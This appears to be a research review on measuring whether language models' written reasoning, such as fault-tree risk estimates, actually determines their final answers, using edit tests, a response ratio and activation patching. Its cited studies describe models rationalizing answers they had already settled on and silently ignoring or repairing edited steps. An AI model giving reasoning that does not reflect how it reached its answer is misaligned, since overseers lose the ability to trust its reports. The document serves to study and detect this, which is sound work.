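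Other studies report how much accuracy models keep when their reasoning stops early, but overall accuracy can stay about the same while many individual answers change. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models kept most of their accuracy with large parts of their reasoning removed, but shorter reasoning also turned some wrong answers into right ones. A test for an early total should therefore compare each early answer with the model's own final answer, whether or not that final answer is correct.

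Probes can be used to look for an early total with less compute, but they can pick up a number the model is about to write rather than one it has settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on a puzzle in which the model considers several candidates by name. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, while another could identify the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With another model and ordinary exam questions, the eventual answer was easier to decode than the candidate about to be named. Decoding "1.6%" just before the model writes it is therefore poor evidence that the model had already settled on that total.

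### A forecaster that usually keeps its first answer

The experiment whose task is closest to risk estimation is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). An AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results. Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast, answered open-ended questions, such as which stadium will host a football match, and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. It answered each question ten times with reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning block that forced an immediate answer.

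| Question set | Rank correlation of confidence, forced and with reasoning | Forced answer matches the usual answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test set and by less on the other two. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. That conclusion fits the main set, but on the newest questions the forced answer differed from the usual one 44% of the time. Some of those differences are probably noise, since a smaller model from the same family often gave different answers to the same question across runs.

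The correlation of 0.90 between the model's confidence with and without reasoning means that it was more confident on much the same questions in both cases. This doesn't show that its answers stayed the same, because the model could recognise which questions are hard and still change its answer to some of them. On those questions, the two confidence figures refer to different answers.

The researchers also looked at the model's *logits*, the scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. With the empty reasoning block in place, they could read the probabilities of whole answers without sampling. These probabilities closely matched the frequencies of the sampled forced answers (r = 0.982), and they included plausible answers that had not come up in 50 runs. The model therefore had several candidate answers before it reasoned. Reasoning then raised the probability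 of the leading candidate on 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended with the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

All of this reasoning was prose, with no components that were supposed to combine into the stated confidence. That confidence was the probability that the model's own answer was right. The experiment shows that a forecaster can settle on an answer before it explains itself. It is uncertain whether a model that has to multiply out a fault tree does the same, though the results on numeric questions suggest that it may do so less often.

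### When the early number matches

A forced answer of 1.5% has at least three possible explanations if the model later writes a tree that comes to 1.6%.

The suspicious explanation is rationalization, in which the model already put risks like this at roughly 1% to 2% and wrote a tree to fit. The tree would then be an unfaithful account of how the model produced its estimate.

Alternatively, the model may have computed something like the tree internally before it wrote anything. It would have estimated how often the power fails, how reliable the backup is and how likely staff are to respond, then combined those estimates. The written tree would then be faithful even though it came after the total, because those components did determine the total. Lanham and colleagues also write that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful.

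Some evidence suggests that models hold intermediate values before they write them down. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave a small open model addition problems and trained probes to detect which columns carry a one. The probes worked at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its working. It is less clear that the model used the values the probes detected. In 64 attempts, Dalton replaced the activations just before one column's calculation with those from a problem with the opposite carry, and the model never produced the complete answer that the swap should have caused.

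The remaining possibility is that the model has two sound ways to reach about the same number. It might get 1.5% from a base rate when it has to answer at once, and 1.6% by multiplying when it has a tree to work from. The later total would then come from the tree, and the forced answer would match it because both methods are reasonable. In this case, the match isn't evidence of how the model reached the later total.

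Two further tests help separate these explanations. In an edit test, the tester changes the generator's 0.10 to 0.40 in the model's own tree and lets the model continue. In the other test, the tester changes the facts in the prompt and forces the model to give a new answer. If the generator failed to start in one of its last ten trials in the original prompt, the tester would change that to four of the last ten.

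| How the model got 1.5% | Total after editing the written tree | New forced answer after changing the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rough idea, with a tree written to match | Stays near 1.6% | Stays near 1.5%, or moves by an amount unrelated to the tree |
| Similar decomposition done internally | May stay near 1.6% or move to 4.4% | Moves to about 4.4% |
| Base rate first, then a real calculation from the tree | Moves to 4.4% | Depends on how the base-rate method uses the generator's record |

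The edit test alone cannot distinguish a rationalization from an internal decomposition, because a model that has already worked out the total may ignore the edited number as a slip. The LessWrong post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* points out that users might even want this behavior, since most people would prefer that a model keep a right answer it has already worked out, even if it makes a mistake in its written working.

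Changing several facts together makes the second test more informative. In the vaccine tree, raising the generator's failure probability from 0.10 to 0.40 multiplies the total by 2.7. But if the transfer switch fails half the time, the same change raises the total only from 5.7% to 7.2%, because the backup is already unreliable. A model that adds some risk for every worrying fact would be unlikely to reproduce that pattern. If the forced answers do reproduce it, they are consistent with the tree, although another internal method could produce the same answers.

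### When the number changes

Suppose the forced answers centre on 6%, and the total after the tree is 1.6%. The gap suggests that the total was not settled before the model wrote the tree. The stated components could have changed the estimate, but so could other factors. For example, unless the question asked specifically about power cuts, the forced answer may include losses that the tree leaves out.

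A longer answer also gives the model more room for computation, whatever the text contains. To control for this, the tester can replace the tree with a string of dots of the same length and then ask for the total. Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with dots and found no gain in accuracy, but current models may differ. The tester can also replace the tree with a prose discussion of the store's risks that contains no probabilities. If that also brings the estimate down to 1.6%, the model did not need the tree's numbers to lower it.

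The length of the reasoning could change a probability even when none of the stated components affects it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that if a model sticks to its first hypothesis, further reasoning will raise its stated confidence without making it more likely to be right. This is a theoretical result with a sketched proof, and Sarfati and colleagues saw no systematic shift in their forecaster's confidence.

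A reasoning model's estimate may fall from 6% to 1.6% in the hidden reasoning, before the printed tree begins. A tester who can see the reasoning can cut it off at successive points to find where the estimate falls. If the estimate reaches 1.6% before any component has a value, the printed components did not cause the fall. If it stays near 6% until the model has written the last component and begun to multiply, the tree is much more likely to be the cause.

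Even then, the evidence shows only when the fall happens. The model might be multiplying the components at that point, or it might have recalled a figure for similar stores. An edit test can help to separate the two explanations.

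## Changing one component and measuring how far the total moves

An edit test changes one component in the model's own text to see whether the total depends on it. If the model computes its total from the tree, a worse generator should raise the total, and the tree's arithmetic gives the size of the increase.

### Running the test

Suppose that the model has written the vaccine tree, multiplied it out and given a total of 1.6%. The tester then takes these steps:

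1. Choose a component, such as the 0.10 for the generator, and a new value, such as 0.30.
2. Use the aggregation rule to compute the total that the new value implies, which is 3.5%.
3. Replace 0.10 with 0.30 in the model's text and delete everything after it.
4. Let the model continue from there until it gives a total.
5. Repeat the continuation many times, say 30.
6. Cut the original text at the same place, leave the 0.10 as it was, and collect another 30 totals for comparison.

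The tester needs to delete the rest of the answer because it contains the old subtotal of 0.162 and the old total, and the model could copy either one. The tester also needs unedited runs because stopping and restarting a model can change its answer even if nothing else changes.

After the cut, the model has to rewrite the components below the generator and might not repeat its old values, so the tester should record the new ones. If the model lowers the chance of a failed rescue from 0.50 to 0.23, the total returns to 1.6%. This differs from ignoring the generator, because the total still follows from the tree. To rule this out, the tester can leave all the later components in place and cut the text where the arithmetic begins, so that the model only has to produce the total.

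The test needs a model that will continue from text it did not write, which is easy to arrange with open models. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, could not reliably apply their edits to commercial models. Some of these models check a signature on their hidden reasoning, which makes it hard to alter. When the researchers put the altered reasoning in a separate message instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

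### What the tree predicts

Edits to ordinary prose reasoning are hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting individual steps, paraphrasing them or replacing them with filler revealed little about what each step does, because a model that lost an important step could still recover the answer from the others. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered nine models' own correct reasoning at five points, for instance by adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. They sampled eight continuations each time, and in most cases the majority still reached the correct answer.

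A fault tree has less redundancy than prose. The generator's 0.10, for example, appears only once. The tester can also use the aggregation rule to calculate how large the effect of a change should be, whereas nobody can say how far a forecast should move when one sentence of prose is removed.

The prediction is simplest when the basic events are independent and each appears only once in the tree, because the total is then linear in each component. Consider the two extremes for the generator. If it always fails, the backup always fails, and the total is 0.20 × 1 × 0.50, or 10%. If it never fails, only the fuel and the switch can bring down the backup, and the total is 0.20 × 0.069 × 0.50, or 0.69%. When the generator fails with probability g, the total is a weighted average of the two:

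total = g × 0.100 + (1 − g) × 0.0069 = 0.0069 + 0.0931g

Reliability engineers call the slope, here 0.0931, the component's *Birnbaum importance*. It equals the total when the event is certain minus the total when the event is impossible. Raising g by 0.20 therefore raises the total by 0.20 × 0.0931 = 0.0186, from 1.62% to 3.48%.

If generator failure appeared in two branches, a model that multiplied gate by gate would produce totals that follow a curve instead of a straight line.

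The same method gives a prediction for every component:

| Component | Stated value | Slope | Edited value | Implied total | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long power cut | 0.20 | 0.081 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 0.71 |
| Generator does not start | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.30 | 3.5% | 0.78 |
| Fuel runs out | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 0.44 |
| Transfer switch fails | 0.02 | 0.086 | 0.06 | 2.0% | 0.19 |
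| Staff do not rescue the stock | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.75 | 2.4% | 0.41 |

Every edit in the table raises the risk, so a model could get the direction right each time by raising its estimate whenever a number looks worrying. The size of each change is harder to get right by accident. The edits to the generator and the switch both triple a probability, but the generator edit should move the total four times as far in log-odds. A model that raises its total by the same amount for both is not using the tree's arithmetic.

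### The response ratio

The *response ratio* is the observed change in the total divided by the change that the aggregation rule predicts, both in log-odds. Suppose the generator edit moves the model's total from 1.62% to 2.0%, when the tree implies 3.48%:

response ratio = [logit(0.0200) − logit(0.0162)] ÷ [logit(0.0348) − logit(0.0162)] = 0.21 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.27

The model's total has moved about a quarter of the way. The ratio is near 1 if the total followed the edit, near 0 if it barely moved, above 1 if it moved too far, and negative if it moved in the wrong direction. The ratio also depends on the scale, and the same answer would score 0.20 in plain probabilities.

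With many runs, the tester averages the log-odds in each arm and then takes the difference. Sarfati and colleagues did something similar when they removed news articles from a forecaster's prompt. They averaged the forecaster's stated probability over three completions and checked whether the shifts stood out from ordinary variation between runs. Three runs would be too few for the vaccine store. If single totals vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds, around the middle of the range Potash found for rewording, three runs in each arm would measure the change only to within about ±0.64, nearly as large as the change the tester hopes to detect.

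Thirty runs in each arm reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.20. For the generator edit, the response ratio would be 0.27 ± 0.26, which rules out a model that fully follows the tree and barely rules out one that ignores it. For the switch edit, the same noise would make the uncertainty about ±1.0, so the test would be useless. A tester with a limited budget should therefore choose components whose edits have large predicted effects.

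The same average can also result from two different kinds of behavior. The ratio will be 0.27 if every run gives about 2.0%, or if about a quarter of the runs give 3.5% and the rest stay at 1.6%. In the first case, the model seems to combine the edited tree with some other estimate. In the second, it recalculates in only some runs. Plotting the individual totals will usually show which is happening.

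The ratio is only meaningful if the unedited total already matches the tree, so recomputing that total should come first. Suppose the model originally stated 3% for a tree that comes to 1.62%, then correctly gives 3.48% after the edit. It has used the edited tree perfectly, but the ratio is only 0.20 because the original total was too high.

The response ratio is a working measure that the published experiments do not report. Most of them test whether a discrete answer changed to the one the edit implied. The closest published measure, in *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), divides the observed effect of an intervention by the largest possible effect. The intervention replaces all the written steps with randomised ones, and the effect is the loss of accuracy. A model that loses all its accuracy scores 100%, whatever wrong answers it gives, whereas the response ratio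 also depends on the value of the new answer.

### Two changes that should cancel

Some models may respond to any conspicuous edit. To check for this, the tester can make two changes whose effects cancel. In the vaccine tree, doubling the chance of a long power cut to 0.40 and halving the chance of a failed rescue to 0.25 leaves the total where it was:

0.40 × 0.162 × 0.25 = 0.0162

To keep both new values, the tester cuts the text after the full list of components, just before the arithmetic. The predicted change is zero, so the response ratio is undefined and the tester reports the raw change in log-odds instead.

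The result is most informative alongside the result of each edit on its own:

| How the model reaches its total | Power cut 0.40 only | Failed rescue 0.25 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the components | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Ignores the components | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Reacts only to numbers that look worse | 3.2% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

A total that stays at 1.6% after both edits does not by itself show that the model used the tree, because a model that ignores the tree would also give 1.6%. So would a model that moves its total only a quarter of the way for each edit, since the two shifts cancel. The control detects a model that responds more to one edit than to the other, and the single edits show how strong each response is.

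### Following an edited number through arithmetic

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran the published experiment most like the generator edit, in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplication and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Then they replaced one intermediate value in the model's working with a random one, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. They counted a trial as a success if the final answer matched the result of simulating the altered calculation.

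In one case, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7 and had written a carry of 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model gave 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what the new carry implies. A model can therefore use a number from its own text in the next calculation, even when the number is wrong.

The edits succeeded less often in multiplication than in the grid problems. They failed most often because the model took a shortcut. When the model multiplied 7967 by 1000 and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9, the next digit in the working changed but the result of that step did not. The model had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1. A model could take a similar shortcut in a fault tree if one factor in an AND gate is 1.0, or if one cause in an OR gate is much more likely than the rest. In either case, it can guess the gate's value without combining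 everything.

This model had learned one fixed procedure from tens of thousands of examples and could not solve the larger problems without written steps. A general-purpose model estimating a risk can choose between methods.

### Edited rubrics, checklists and traces

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran the edit test on general-purpose models. They chose four tasks in which the model first writes a structured intermediate answer and a fixed rule then determines the final one, so that every edit implies exactly one new result:

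- **Chemistry grading.** The model marks six to eight rubric items true or false for a student's answer, and the grade is the number marked true. The edit flips entries in the rubric.
- **Fact-checking.** The model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim and then decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. The edit flips answers.
- **Table claims.** The model writes a formal query that checks a claim against a table, and the verdict is the query's result. The edit changes a column or an operator in the query.
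- **Code tracing.** The model lists the values of a short program's variables line by line and then gives the output. The edit changes one value.

After each edit, the model saw the original problem again, followed by its own answer with the altered structure. The text stopped just before the final grade, verdict or output, leaving the model to write only that. The twelve models were all open models from 2024 and 2025, with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters, and came from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The researchers turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and removed random sampling, so each test gave a single answer.

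The table shows how often the final answer matched the structure above it. Each figure is a simple average over the twelve models.

| Task | Match before the edit | Match after the edit | Match both times | Gap, in points | Share of initial matches that still matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 | 72% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 | 65% |
| Table claims | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 | 75% |
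| Code tracing | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 | 49% |

The gap is the rate of matching before the edit minus the rate of matching both before and after it. Somov and colleagues report a gap of about 18 to 23 points on every task except table claims. Their averages seem to leave out the largest model, which had the widest gap of all on code tracing. Including it gives the slightly higher figures here. They conclude that the structures influence the models' answers but do not reliably determine them.

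That conclusion is reasonable, but the gap exaggerates how much the edits matter. Any mistake after the edit, including an error in adding up the rubric, lowers the share of answers that match both times and so widens the gap. On the grading task, the match rate fell only from 63% to 58% after the edits. The last column is easier to interpret. When a grade agreed with the model's own rubric, it also agreed with the edited rubric 72% of the time. A model that ignored the edits would score close to zero on this measure, because each edit changes the right answer. The fact-checking and table tasks have only two possible verdicts, so a model that changes its answer for any reason will give the right one.

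In one grading example, a student explained why each electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom than the one before. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6.

In a second example, the model marked four items true for another student but gave a grade of 6. The paper describes this rubric as supporting a 6, but the rule is to count the items marked true, which gives 4. When the researchers substituted the correct rubric, which had only two true items, the model gave a 2. The rubric's total fell by two points and the model's grade fell by four, so the response ratio, measured in points, would be 2. The ratio is this high because the model's first grade didn't follow from its rubric, not because the model overreacted to the substitution.

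### Corrupting and correcting edits

The two examples show the two kinds of edit in the study. The researchers corrupted a model's structure when it was right and replaced it with the correct one when it was wrong. Most models followed the corrupting edits more often than the correcting ones. The difference was clearest for grading and table claims and smallest for fact-checking.

This result is odd if models ignore edits mainly because they notice that the new value is wrong, since they should then follow corrections more readily than corrupting edits. Corrections apply only where the model made a mistake, so they fall on harder questions, which may explain part of the difference. A correction may also change several entries at once, as in the second grading example, while a corrupting edit can change just one.

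The asymmetry matters because people who use a risk estimate will mostly make corrections. An engineer who checks the maintenance records and changes the generator's 0.10 to 0.30 wants the total to change accordingly. Tests that use only arbitrary values may overstate how well the model handles a real correction. The test should include edits that move a component closer to the evidence and edits that move it further away, with both increases and decreases in case the model raises its estimate more readily than it lowers it.

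Somov and colleagues also told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should trust it over the original problem. The effect was inconsistent. With the strongest wording, Qwen-3 32B matched both times on 76% of fact-checking items, up from 50%, while the largest Qwen model fell from 10% to 1%. Most scores on code tracing hardly changed. An edit test for a risk estimate should probably leave out such instructions, because a model that follows them may still ignore its components when it isn't told to use them.

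### When the model can answer without its components

Chemistry grading is the closest of the four tasks to a fault tree. Both combine a list of separate judgments into a numerical total using a short arithmetic rule, and the exact total is hard to get without the parts. When Somov and colleagues asked for the grade without a rubric, the models were right only 27% of the time. Larger models generally did better on the edit test in chemistry grading, with a gap of 6 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 10 for Qwen-3 32B, compared with 27 for the smallest Qwen model and 36 for Gemma-2 2B.

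However, a rubric needs only counting, whereas the vaccine tree needs several multiplications and subtractions, which a model may get wrong if it has to give the total without written working. The study also scored each grade as right or wrong, so if the edited rubric implied a 6, a model that moved from 7 to 6.5 would get the same score as one that stayed at 7. The response ratio for the move to 6.5 would be 0.5.

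The models often answered from the original problem instead of the edited structure when they could do the task directly. Code tracing is the clearest case, because the prompt contains the whole program. One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. If the tester changes the intermediate value from 4 to 7, the trace implies an output of 14, but the model can still get 8 from the program. The largest Qwen model matched its own trace 74% of the time before the edits and 17% afterwards. The smallest matched 26% of the time both before and after. Somov and colleagues think the stronger models compute the answer from the program instead of the trace, and they found that most of the gap disappeared when software computed the answer from the trace.

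Fact-checking fits the same explanation. The models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist and 59% with one, so they evidently did not need it. The table claims fit less well. Models averaged 41% accuracy without the query and 49% with it, and the narrow gap there mostly reflects how rarely they matched their own queries. Four tasks that differ in so many ways are not enough to establish the explanation.

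Fu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they tested the same model on two kinds of arithmetic. They found that GPT-4 relied on its written steps much more for multiplication than for addition. When they replaced the steps with randomised ones, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication and from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition.

They also tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it writes out its steps. Randomising only the earlier reasoning barely affected its answers. Randomising the printed steps, with the earlier reasoning left intact, cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition and from 99.0% to 65.2% on multiplication. An edit to a printed fault tree could therefore move the total even when the model has already worked out an answer in its hidden reasoning. R1 dates from early 2025, though, and newer models may rely more on their earlier reasoning.

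Estimating risk falls somewhere between these tasks. A model can guess a store's risk without a tree, as the forced answers show, but it is unlikely to guess the exact number that an altered tree implies. If the prompt reports that the generator failed in one of its last ten trials, the model can recalculate the 0.10 and ignore the edited value of 0.30. If the 0.10 was the model's own guess, nothing in the prompt contradicts the edit. The same model might therefore have a high response ratio for components it guessed and a low one for those it took from the prompt, so it is worth testing both kinds.

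### Inserting a flawed argument

Two other studies edited reasoning that is less like a fault tree. Han and colleagues built *RFEval* from 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with the model's normal answer.

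They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions. Its normal output had to support one answer throughout or explain any change of answer. Its output after the flawed argument had to do the same. The inserted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. They left out cases where the model had already favored the wrong answer that the inserted argument supported.

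The twelve open reasoning models failed this test 49.7% of the time. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73% of its outputs counting as faithful, and Magistral-Small did worst, with 26%. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. For example, a model would continue from the flawed argument and then give the correct answer without mentioning that it had changed course. The models also differed by subject:

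| Area | Faithful outputs, average over models |
|---|---|
| Code generation | 24% |
| Mathematics | 28% |
| Understanding a passage | 52% |
| Reasoning from tables | 58% |
| Paper review | 58% |
| Logic | 58% |
| Legal decisions | 70% |

The low score for mathematics may not carry over to fault trees. Mathematics problems have definite correct answers, so a model has a reason to reject a flawed argument. The study counts a model as unfaithful if it points out the flaw and keeps its original answer, because the argument did not change that answer. A model estimating risk for a vaccine store has no correct answer to check against, and a failure probability of 0.30 is not a logical error. The study also records only which answer a model supports, so it does not measure how far an estimate moves.

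Han and colleagues found that models trained on worked examples became less faithful after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Faithfulness scores fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Fu and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that such training makes answers depend more on the written steps. Both could be right, because they used different tests. A model may lose accuracy when all its steps are random, yet still correct a single flaw in a coherent argument without mentioning it. Altering one component of a fault tree is more like introducing a single flaw, but neither study shows how this training affects a response ratio.

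The other study gives much weaker evidence. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of a GPT-4o agent's first reasoning step, let the agent continue from there, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases, 96% of scientific ones and 20% of mathematical ones. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave almost the same answer.

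The difference between the subjects fits the other evidence, since GPT-4o can recall climate facts without reasoning but needs its steps more in a calculation. However, the paper has a single author, and it describes a dataset of 500 queries but later discusses an audit of only 30 reasoning traces. The similarity score would also work badly for risk estimates. Two answers might describe the same vaccine store and the same causes of failure but put the risk at 1.6% and 3.5%. A judge of overall meaning could easily rate them as equivalent, even though the model had followed the edit exactly.

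## Why an edit test can mislead, and how to check it

Text edits can mislead in both directions. A model may follow an edited number even though it did not use the tree to produce its original total. It may also reject an edit to a tree that it had used properly.

### Following an edit without having used the original

Suppose the model recalled 1.6% as a typical figure for stores like this one and wrote a tree to match. After an edit, the total may stay at 1.6%, but it may also change. If the tester changes the generator's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 and cuts the text before the arithmetic, the input ends with a list of probabilities and an unfinished calculation. The obvious way to continue is to do the calculation, which gives 3.5%. The response ratio is then 1, even though the original total did not come from the tree.

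One sign of this error is that the forced answer stays near 1.6% when the tester changes the generator's record in the prompt, even though the written total changes with every edit to the tree. With an open model, the tester can also change the model's internal representation of the number without changing the text.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For the generator, the tester would do the following:

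1. Run the model on a tree that puts the generator at 0.30, and save the activations at that number's tokens after one layer, say the eighth.
2. Run the model on the original tree, which says 0.10, and overwrite the activations at the same place with the saved ones.
3. Let the model continue until it gives a total.
4. Repeat with other layers, and with tokens that have nothing to do with the generator as a control.

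The 0.10 in the text stays the same throughout, so if the total still moves to 3.5%, the model's later calculation depends on the information about the generator in those activations.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch reveals only what differs between the two runs. Here only the generator's value differs, so the test would not show whether the model treats the backup as an OR gate or an AND gate.

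They also explain why a failed patch is weak evidence. If the generator's value reaches the total by two routes, patching one leaves the other intact, so the total may not change. Some models also have backup parts that take over when researchers disrupt the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup parts made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

A successful patch can mislead too, because the altered activations may trigger a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models to see whether existing checks would find them. Measuring how far the patched activations lay from normal ones did not reliably detect the pathways, and on one task it did worse than chance. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem.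 The figure was about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only for a search designed to avoid the model's main signal, so it is weak evidence about ordinary patching.

### Patching and text editing on the same steps

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares the two methods directly. Each prompt contains facts about made-up words, in the form "The r of X is Y", and a question that takes two to six lookups, or hops, to answer. The model writes the result of each hop as a numbered step and then gives its answer.

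For each step, the researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would give a different word and lead to a different final answer. They saved the activations from where the model wrote that word and patched them into the original run. A step counted as causally used only if the answer changed to the exact word that the altered step implied. They also ran an ordinary edit test on the same steps by replacing the written word.

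| Test on Qwen3-4B | Answers that changed to the predicted word |
|---|---|
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patch the step's activations at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch a random position instead of the step | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |

In a further control, patching in a word that did not appear in the problem changed the answer to that word in only 1% to 15% of cases. Patching a step had a strong effect in the early and middle layers, but none by layer 20 of 36.

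When the researchers compared the two methods on each step, 111 steps passed only the text edit and 14 passed only the patch. They conclude that text editing overstates how often models use their stated steps, by 11.4 percentage points in this comparison.

Part of that gap probably comes from the limits of patching. The model cannot answer without the facts in the prompt, yet patching those facts changed the answer only 83% of the time. If 83% is the ceiling, the stated steps fall about six points short of it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also acknowledge that patching an early layer is close to replacing the word itself, so the patch may share some of the text edit's weaknesses.

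The gap was largest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points for two hops compared with 6.6 points for six. A text edit may therefore overstate a model's reliance on its stated decomposition most when the fault tree is small, since a capable model has other ways to reach the answer.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps than the larger model did. Patching changed its answer as predicted 54.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for text editing. The patching rate fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. The researchers tested only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 120 of 250 runs for this model and 224 for the larger one.

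The experiment used two small models from one family and a synthetic lookup task. Its result is still a good reason to treat a high response ratio as an upper bound, but it doesn't justify subtracting 11 points from results on a fault tree.

### Implausible values and repairs

A sensible estimator should reject some edits. Suppose the prompt describes a new generator with a service contract, and the edit changes its failure probability from 0.10 to 0.95. The new value looks like a typing error, and a model that ignores it may still have used 0.10 to produce its original estimate.

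If this is happening, the response ratio falls as the edits become more extreme. The tester can try 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, which imply totals of 2.1%, 3.5%, 6.3% and 9.5%. A ratio near 1 for the first two and near 0 for the last suggests that the model uses the component but disregards implausible values. The tester can avoid this problem by keeping the edits within the range that the evidence allows.

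In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) added either 1 or 101 to a number in a model's correct solution to a word problem. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all now old models, recovered the right answer more often after the larger change. Random typos in the preceding text also made recovery more common, so a careless edit could by itself lower the response ratio. GPT-4 recovered most often when the altered number had appeared correctly earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong value appeared twice.

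Larger models seem to repair more errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution with one wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The smallest models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost much less. Response ratios could therefore fall as models improve, even if they use their own steps as much as before.

A model sometimes repairs an edit silently, so a tester who searches only for remarks such as "Wait" or a restatement of the old value will miss some repairs. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered the reasoning of four open models and asked them whether anyone had modified it. The models did only slightly better than guessing when warned that changes were possible, and no better than guessing without the warning. When told that someone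 had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. They almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies commented on the odd word, and fewer than one in a thousand identified it as a substitution. Yet in every model, the text after a swap became less predictable by the model's own probabilities. This measure is crude, since odd text is harder to continue whatever made it odd, but it shows that an edit can affect a model even when the model doesn't comment on it.

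For a fault tree, the tester should compare every number after the cut with those in the unedited runs. If the model silently repaired the edit, the comparison will show a component restored to its original value, a changed neighboring component, or arithmetic that doesn't use the edited value.

### Edits that change the calculation

A repair can also begin inside the model, before it writes anything. At Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, studied this in GPT-OSS-20B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They put its reasoning into a fixed format for 256 sums. For 111 + 435, the working is:

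111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

They then changed one number, for instance the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps like this one. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum into the next sentence, it wrote the edited number about half the time and the original answer otherwise.

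The researchers also let the model continue freely after an edit and sorted 60 of the results by hand:

| What the model did | Share of continuations |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Worked with the error, then gave the correct answer anyway | 13.3% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

In one case, the model cancelled the error in "252 + 500" by changing it to "252 + 500 − 325". A model that lowers the chance of a failed rescue to offset a worse generator would be doing much the same thing.

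So far this could simply mean that the model did not need its working. To check, Kang and colleagues looked at *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. They recorded how the model distributed its attention on 20 other, unedited problems, then forced it to use the same distribution on the edited ones. For the step 511 + 30, the model now followed the edit 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. When the forced attention came from edited problems instead, it followed the edit 14.7% of the time. The model apparently draws on this number in ordinary runs but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number conflicts with the rest of the text.

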